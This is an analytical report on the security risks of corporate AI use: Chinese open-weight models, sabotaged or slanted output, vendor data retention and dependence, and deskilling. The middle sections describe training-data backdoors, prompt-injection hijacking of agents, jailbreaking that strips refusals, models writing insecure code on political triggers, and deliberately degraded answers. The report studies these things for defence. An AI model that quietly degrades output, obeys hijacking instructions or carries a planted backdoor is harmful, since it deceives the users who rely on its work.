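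The three companies use the models differently. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash was using 25 Chinese model families, each of which had cost at least 5,000 dollars to run. Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026) reports that Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

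The chairmen's concerns separate into at least four mechanisms, and hosting the model at home affects each of them differently.

| Mechanism | Steps | What domestic hosting does |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Users send prompts; a server within reach of Chinese law stores them; the state obtains them; someone uses them against the company or its customers | Cuts the second step, unless other software or a subcontractor sends the data out |
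| Different behaviour in some settings | A prompt touches on a certain subject; the model gives worse or slanted output; a person accepts it; the company or a customer suffers the result | Leaves every step |
| Dependence | The company builds products on the model; the developer or a government changes the terms; the company cannot replace the model in time | Prevents a remote shut-off; leaves the rest |
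| Stronger tools for attackers | A developer publishes a capable model; an attacker removes its safeguards; the attacker uses it to break into the company | Leaves every step |

**Data sent abroad.** The April letter to Airbnb distinguished between a company that sends prompts to a remote service and one that runs the model on infrastructure it controls. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that, in the first case, fragments that reveal little individually can add up to sensitive business information. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) mentions a 2017 Chinese law that requires domestic companies to assist state intelligence. But a company can only hand over data it has, and the developer of a downloaded model doesn't have the users' data. According to IANS, the committees accept that hosting on American soil makes it much less likely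 that users' data will go straight to China. Airbnb and DoorDash also said that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. The published facts therefore make this mechanism less likely for Airbnb's use of Qwen, and a record of the servers' outgoing traffic with no unexplained connections would make it less likely still.

**Different behaviour in some settings.** A model's behaviour comes with its parameters, so moving them to another country does not change it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The finding supports the second step in the chain. The first step, a prompt that mentions such a subject, is more likely at some companies than at others. A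 travel assistant probably receives such prompts more often than an assistant that writes refund code, and each company could search its own prompts to check. Customers who do not know which model is inside a product, as in the Anysphere case, have no reason to test it for that model's known weaknesses. Anysphere also trained Kimi further on code, which could have weakened the original behaviour or left it intact.

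The best evidence on dependence came from DoorDash, which told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose telecommunications equipment became so common that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is weaker for a company like DoorDash, which could switch most of its uses quickly.

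Domestic hosting reduces dependence, because a company that hosts its own copy of a model avoids the sort of overnight loss of access that Anthropic's customers suffered in June, though it would gradually fall behind if it could not get newer versions. This harm does not require a hostile decision. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese government leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

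The US government could also cause the interruption. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A company that had built on one would then have to replace it on the government's timetable. According to the report, Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" its Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, though Constantin notes that the company has made no decision and set no date.

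**Stronger tools for attackers.** This mechanism has the most alarming evidence of the four. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs without human help. NIST called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Bot Mutiny cites the committees' figures on its safeguards, which show that an estimated $4,400 could be enough to reduce the share of requests it refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The foreword also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made testing tool that contained a DeepSeek model.

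However, none of this depends on which model the victim uses. A bank that banned every Chinese model would face the same attacker with the same tool. The mechanism belongs in the payments company's general security plan, but it adds almost nothing to the extra risk of choosing one coding assistant over another. It is a reason for governments to worry about the release of such models, but using it in an argument about what Airbnb should run on its own servers makes that argument look stronger than it is.

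We can also test the chairmen's recommendations by naming the step each would cut. One recommendation, an "AI bill of materials", would list the models inside a product. It would not cut any step directly, but Cursor's customers could use it to see which behaviour to test for and which supplier they indirectly depend on. A ban in federal systems would cut the first three chains for those systems, but not the fourth. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, says the Trump administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models but would not restrict it.

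The companies have said little in public. Constantin reports that Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and that Cursor and DoorDash did not respond. Part of the case for using the models comes from the committees, who recognised in their July letter to DoorDash that the models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation, as quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). The sharpest criticism of the inquiry appeared in Chinese state media, where Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. On the other side, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies said in Smalley's *US companies’ use of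 Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. Both are claims about motives, and either could be true without making any step in the four chains more or less likely.

If the payments company's assistant turned out to use a Chinese model, the company could use the same table. The vendor's domestic servers would address most of the first row, if the contract and network records both showed that the servers were domestic. The company would have to test for the second row itself. For the third, it could ask the vendor how long changing the model would take and whether anyone had ever tried it.

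## Outputs that are quietly worse, slanted or sabotaged

An AI tool can do harm while it appears to work. The payments company's assistant might write refund code that passes its tests but lacks a permission check. A model that summarises customers' complaints might play down those about one supplier. Neither problem triggers an error message, and whoever accepts the output has little reason to look at it again.

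Such output can have three causes. It may be an unintended side effect of training. An outsider may have tampered with the model or the material it reads. Or the supplier may intend the output to be worse, for everyone or for certain customers. Customers often can't tell these causes apart, because in each case they see only code with a vulnerability.

The cause still affects what the customer should do. A side effect usually occurs at a rate that tests can measure, whereas somebody who has planted a flaw can wait to use it until it would do the most damage. Changing vendors would solve the problem if the vendor was hostile, but not if the flaw was in the open-weight model and the new vendor used the same one.

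### A probable side effect: political words and insecure code

The best-documented case concerns DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

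The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. With each task they gave the model a standing instruction to generate code, and they varied the end of that instruction to say who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system based in Tibet. They tried 121 of these settings and ran every task five times in each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code.

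The researchers ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. As a check, a person scored 85 of the answers, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instruction had no added description, and in 27.2% when the code was described as being for a control system in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans.

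In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for PHP code involving payments. It wrote secure code when the prompt did not mention a customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely. The code was not valid PHP, although the accompanying text described it as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked several times for a web application for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and in the one they describe, anyone could open the administrator's panel. A website for football fans had flaws too, but they were much milder.

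The 27.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fifty tasks run five times give 250 answers per setting, so it represents 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at baseline if the baseline also used 250 answers. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in thirty, so with 121 settings, a few such gaps are likely even if the descriptions have no effect. CrowdStrike does not say whether it corrected for this. The pattern is better evidence than any single figure, because Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be unlikely to stand out together by chance.

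The judge's errors are a smaller problem. Errors made equally often in every setting would make a real gap look smaller. They could create a false gap only if the political words also affected the judge, and 85 answers are too few to rule that out.

It would also help to know how other models behaved with the same political words. CrowdStrike published baseline rates for two Western models, but writers at Lawfare, which covers law and national security, had to assume that those models did better than DeepSeek-R1 on the Tibetan control system. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* lists the baselines, which help readers judge the size of the effect. In the table, a reasoning model is one that works through a problem in writing before answering.

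| Model | Description added | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Western reasoning model, 120 billion parameters | None | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | None | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | None | 43% |
| Western non-reasoning model, 70 billion parameters | None | 51% |

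Even when the prompt contained no political words, the smaller Western model wrote vulnerable code nearly twice as often as DeepSeek-R1 did when asked for the control system in Tibet. A company that avoided DeepSeek because of the study and chose that model would have got less secure code.

CrowdStrike sells security products and follows its findings with an advertisement for its main platform, so it has a commercial reason to publicise alarming results. However, it describes its method in enough detail for others to try something similar. Nobody seems to have published a replication on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the effect persists in the models companies are now choosing between.

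CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It offers another possible explanation. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. Training the model to comply might have taught it to associate a word such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected its code. This would be an example of what researchers call "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

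The model's refusals fit this explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, and in many of those cases it had already written a detailed plan in its reasoning. This looks more like the result of training to avoid a subject than like sabotage, because a refusal is obvious to the user. If the explanation is correct, the insecure code was an unintended side effect of political training that DeepSeek did intend.

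### Tampering by an outsider

An outsider can interfere with a model before its release by adding material to its training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The usual assumption was that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data to plant a backdoor. That would make large models hard to attack, because their datasets are so big.

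*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and not much on their share of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

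The planted behaviour was harmless. The models produced gibberish when they encountered a certain phrase, and in another experiment a model switched from English to German. The experiments do not show how many documents an attacker would need to plant a more complicated behaviour, such as a hidden tendency to omit permission checks. DeepSeek-R1 is also about fifty times the size of the largest model tested. But the result does weaken the reassuring assumption that a small attack would have little effect in a large dataset.

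Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, and that how much it weakened depended on how the backdoor had been planted. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The planted behaviour was more serious there, because the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

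Both findings matter to the payments company because its vendor adapted the open-weight model. The vendor's training might have weakened an existing backdoor or introduced a new one. The company should therefore ask where the vendor got its training examples. These often come from outside contractors, although researchers know less about how practical an attack through contractors would be.

An outsider can also act after release through prompt injection (also called agent hijacking). This requires no access to the model, so a checksum would not reveal it.

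The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on a secure model were particularly likely to work on a less secure one, but the reverse was not true.

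### Intent by the supplier

Suppliers can have reasons to give some customers worse answers, and in September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that they do so. The agencies' joint advisory (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by collecting the models' answers on a huge scale and using them to train their own, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

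The advisory is about copying, so it adds little to the case that Chinese models contain backdoors. It is relevant here because its second recommendation is that American developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. CyberInsider reports that the agencies suggest degrading answers only when the developer is highly confident it is dealing with a copier. It also reports that the copiers run quality checks to catch altered answers.

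This may be a reasonable defence, but it means a developer could quietly give one account worse answers than another, and might pick the wrong account. Signs of copying include new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately and automated activity around the clock. A company that moved 200 developers and its automated tests onto a new service in one week could show both. The payments company does not face this risk with its current assistant, because the vendor runs its own copy of an open-weight model, but it might if it switched to a hosted American service.

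Altered answers could also affect people who were never the target. If a Chinese developer trained an open-weight model on those answers, anyone who later used the model could get weaker output. There is some evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread this way. The smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that CrowdStrike tested is a Llama model from the American company Meta, trained further on the full model's answers. It often reacted to political words even more strongly than the full model did.

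### Telling the causes apart

No single test separates the three causes, but each tends to leave different evidence.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of training | Output gets somewhat worse across a family of related subjects | The official copy behaves the same way, and the training records explain it |
| Tampering by an outsider | Output is normal until a particular phrase or document appears | Somebody finds the planted material, or one copy of the model differs from the official one |
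| Intent by the supplier | Output is worse for chosen subjects or customers | Internal instructions, an employee's account, or different answers to the same request from different accounts |

The pattern in DeepSeek-R1 looks more like a side effect than a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor worked almost every time straight after poisoning, and similar phrases did not trigger it. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1's code got worse by only about eight percentage points when prompts involved Tibet, and it also got worse for other sensitive subjects. This evidence is only suggestive, since a careful saboteur might choose a weaker, less precise effect that looked like an accident.

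Comparing copies of a model can narrow down where a slant comes from. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and several mostly Western models to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the others in all ten categories of question, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On sensitive topics in American politics, the two versions gave nearly indistinguishable results. Something about the hosting must have changed the answers, such as a filter, a standing instruction or a modified model. A customer who tested only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

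The payments company could run the same coding tasks on its vendor's assistant and on the official open-weight model. If only the assistant writes worse code, the vendor probably caused the problem or something happened to its copy of the model. If both do, the problem was there before the vendor downloaded the model. The developer may have intended it, caused it by accident or trained on data that someone else had poisoned.

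Researchers can also look inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal workings of models with different designs and identified a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To measure the feature's effect, the researchers strengthened and weakened it while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet. This kind of work can show that a slant is in the parameters rather than in a host's filter, but not who wanted it there.

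Evidence of intent has to come from people and their records, and a buyer will rarely have access to either. The payments company will often have to write "cause unknown" in its threat model. It can still choose safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as code review and the payment cap.

The payments company can also measure the effect itself. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. The company could take tasks from its own repository and give each one to the assistant twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the country of the shop receiving the money. Reviewers who do not know which version they are reading would then look for flaws.

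The test should include the assistant's standing instructions, which the vendor probably writes, because CrowdStrike put its political words there. It should also include files the assistant reads while it works. Payment software often contains lists of countries and regions, so a sensitive name could reach the model even if no developer typed it.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on how common the flaws are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 19% to 27%, the company would need roughly 400 answers in each group. To detect a rise from one flaw in every 1,000 answers to two, it would need about 23,000 in each group. An automated judge that was wrong 9% of the time would be useless for detecting such a small rise. Even with enough answers, finding no rise would not rule out a backdoor.

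### Whether country of origin predicts the harm

Testing is expensive, so a buyer might want a shortcut, and the most popular one is a model's country of origin. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Two of CAISI's evaluations provide a rough test of whether origin is a good guide.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. On one hijacking task, the rates were 37% for R1-0528 and 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,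 Warn Researchers*. R1-0528 also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

The release had a political purpose. The White House had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to scrutinise which models the agency chose and which results it emphasised, but a gap of 37% to 4% is too large for presentation to explain.

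The next leading Chinese model resisted hijacking better, which suggests that Chinese origin doesn't in itself make models easy to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. The evaluators tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, chose the best one for each situation and hid it in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of them worked. The evaluators then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

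The remaining gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models supports only limited conclusions, because the automated attacks covered just one task. The American models also had their usual outside filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without any, as a customer hosting it might. The filters may explain more of the gap than the models' country of origin does. The evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 were nine months apart, so some of the difference between those two may reflect general progress in defending against such attacks.

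Still, a buyer who predicted GLM-5.2's result from DeepSeek's would have been badly wrong. Other findings about Chinese models have also gone out of date quickly. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. By May 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

A model's origin is a better guide to political slant. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. More recent models show the same tendency. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 fact-based claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of requests involving these claims, compared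 with 96% for benign claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims than for the benign ones. For ten of the 19 models, the difference was less than ten points.

The language of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. A company could test its travel assistant in English, find little wrong, and still give Chinese-speaking customers slanted answers.

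The difference between Chinese and American models is less clear when researchers compare them as groups. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models' refusals are sensitive to China's domestic politics. But its evidence that they single out political requests more than American models do was not statistically significant, and the estimate changed with the choice of models. The study also could not establish whether national regulation caused the behaviour.

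American models have slants of their own. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate policies and varied which government endorsed them. When the models had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave an average of 82.2 to policies endorsed by the United States and 70.2 to those endorsed by China. Claude Sonnet gave averages of 72.0 and 53.9. DeepSeek's scores barely differed between the governments when it gave only a number, but they differed more when it had to explain them, so a test that asked only for numbers could have missed the slant. Comparisons also depend on which American models they include. Hansen, a reporter for the technology site MeriTalk, points out that CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to generate misinformation and hateful language.

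Models are becoming harder to label as American or Chinese. It is not obvious which label fits a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or Cursor's Composer 2, which an American company built on Kimi.

For the payments company, origin mainly helps in deciding what to test and whom to ask. If the base model is Chinese, the company has reason to include Tibet and Taiwan among the details it varies, and to run the test in every language its developers use. Origin also indicates which government could pressure the model's developer, which matters for the third cause. It is a poor guide to how often the assistant will omit a permission check or obey an instruction hidden in a library. For that, the company needs results for the exact model and version its vendor runs. Even if that model were GLM-5.2, CAISI's assessment would not supply all the results needed, because it covered hijacking but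 did not test for political slant or measure how often the model's ordinary code was insecure.

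## Stored data, dependence, lost skill and shared errors

Some harms build up while people use a tool as intended, even if the model produces no bad output and nobody attacks it. The vendor's store of prompts grows, the customer comes to rely on the vendor, developers get less practice, and more companies run the same model. On most days nothing goes wrong, so a team that looks only for incidents will leave these harms out of its threat model.

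### Stored data

A developer asks the payments company's assistant about refund code. The assistant sends the vendor the question and the surrounding files, which may contain a forgotten password, and the vendor keeps a log. Months later, someone outside the payments company reads the log and uses it against the company or its customers. That person could be a lawyer with a court order, an employee of the vendor, or an intruder who got in through one of the vendor's suppliers.

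Such logs can contain more than people expect. Google points out that prompts can be much longer than web searches, and that an application's logs may include information from connected tools such as a calendar. As an example of data being mishandled, it cites Samsung's ban on ChatGPT, which came after the company discovered that private source code had leaked through prompts.

The best evidence on court orders comes from the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, at the request of the Times and other news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI called the order sweeping and unprecedented. OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted chats within 30 days, along with material that businesses sent through its API, the interface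 for building its models into other software. The policy had an exception for legal requirements, which the order triggered.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT, the Team version for small businesses, and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, though the court confirmed Enterprise's exclusion only on 27 May. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

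OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) exempted older logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. An organisation could therefore lose the benefit of the vendor's deletion policy because its domain was named in a lawsuit to which it was not a party.

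The publishers also wanted to read the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million logs in July 2025, and that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November a magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

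OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant, as The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports. The court disagreed, partly because conversations that did not reproduce any articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. The judges considered users' privacy but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order protected it sufficiently. They also noted that users had given OpenAI the data voluntarily. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered the production of another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

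OpenAI held tens of billions of logs. If the total were 40 billion, a random sample of 20 million would contain only 0.05% of them, but someone with 2,000 conversations would still have about a 63% chance of having at least one included.

A business has good reason to doubt this would happen to it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations did not come from Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers. OpenAI also restricted how the Times could copy and print the data, and none of these accounts describes a user who suffered a loss. However, the earlier preservation order did affect businesses. Removing personal details would also do little to protect source code, since a competitor might recognise a company's refund system without seeing a name.

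The payments company had assumed in its threat model that the vendor deletes code after 30 days. It should now add "unless a court orders otherwise", and ask whether the vendor needs to store the code at all. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring, though vendors often say they need logs to detect misuse. If the vendor keeps nothing, the company will need its own record of what the assistant did, and a court could demand that too. An early sign of trouble would be a lawsuit in which the vendor's outputs are likely to be evidence.

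There is less evidence about vendors' employees. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks* describes chat logs as highly susceptible to misuse and unauthorised access by employees, but doesn't report how often either occurs. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data it had preserved. A customer can ask its vendor how many people have such access and whether anyone reviews the access logs.

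### A vendor's own suppliers

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the agents exploited weaknesses in third-party software used for tasks such as sales and human resources. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's security.

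Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems held basic account records and business contact details for some customers and partners.

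Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the third-party tools. Both accounts of the timing could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours exclude the failed attempts.

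Cathedral sells AI security tools and, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, has contracts with at least three federal agencies. It therefore benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and concluded that the startup had found significant problems. He said companies generally have difficulty with connected third-party software, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

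The agents did not reach any customer prompts, so the intrusion is only indirect evidence for a customer worried about its own. But it shows that a well-resourced AI developer can protect its models and still be exposed through ordinary office software. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a report of another incident, in April 2026, in which a group used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor to gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The group located the model with the help of details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

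The payments company can plant a fake password in its repository that unlocks nothing but raises an alarm when anyone tries it. If the alarm went off, the company would know that somebody had read the code, but not whether they got it from the vendor, a supplier or the company itself. The company should also ask the vendor which suppliers hold the company's code and which hold only its contact details.

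### Dependence on a vendor

Companies come to depend on one AI model through sensible decisions. Their developers adapt instructions to the model, write scripts around its interface and stop maintaining the old way of working. Switching takes longer each year, and often nobody measures how long. When the vendor or a government then changes something, the company has to accept it because it cannot switch in time.

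The change could be in the price, as when Anysphere altered the $20 monthly plan for Cursor in June 2025. It replaced the plan's 500 requests a month with $20 worth of use at the model developers' prices. Some customers used up their allowance after a few requests to an expensive model and received unexpected charges. In *Clarifying our pricing* (2025), Anysphere apologised and offered refunds. The subscription fee had stayed the same, so a buyer who tracked only that would have missed the increase.

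The vendor could also change its terms. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. For those who agreed, it extended the storage period from 30 days to five years (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The change did not apply to business accounts, but a developer who used a personal account for work and agreed could have had an employer's code stored for the longer period.

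Silent changes are harder to document, because customers can notice a decline without being able to prove it. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's answers, a change less obvious than GPT-4o's agreeable update. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic reported that one bug sent requests to the wrong type of server and affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company said it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand, and this decline was accidental, but it would have harmed a customer's code just as a deliberate one would.

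Even a powerful customer can suddenly lose access to an AI model. On 23 June 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5. That same month, a government order led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer.

These changes would probably not be severe for the payments company. Suppose the assistant costs $40 per developer each month and the price rises tenfold. The company would pay an extra $864,000 a year, far below its $50 million threshold, and it could cancel. Losing the assistant for 19 days would delay new features, but payments would continue because the live system does not use it. Dependence is much more dangerous for a company that uses a model to approve payments or answer emergency calls.

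The best way to measure dependence is to have one team work for a week each year with a rival assistant or none, and record what stops working. If the week goes worse each year, dependence is growing. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months shows that dependence can vary widely within a single company. To detect unannounced changes to the assistant, the company could run the same coding tasks every week and investigate when the results shift but no update has been announced.

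### Lost skill and over-reliance

If the assistant writes most of the refund code, developers will spend more time approving code and less time writing it. They may become worse at noticing a missing permission check, or stop looking carefully because the assistant is usually right. Their results will still look good until the assistant makes an unusual mistake or stops working.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who had become used to this help found fewer adenomas without it.

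Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor had the tool's help. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure for unaided examinations was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a commentary published with the study, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad described the finding as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

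The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a published reaction that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

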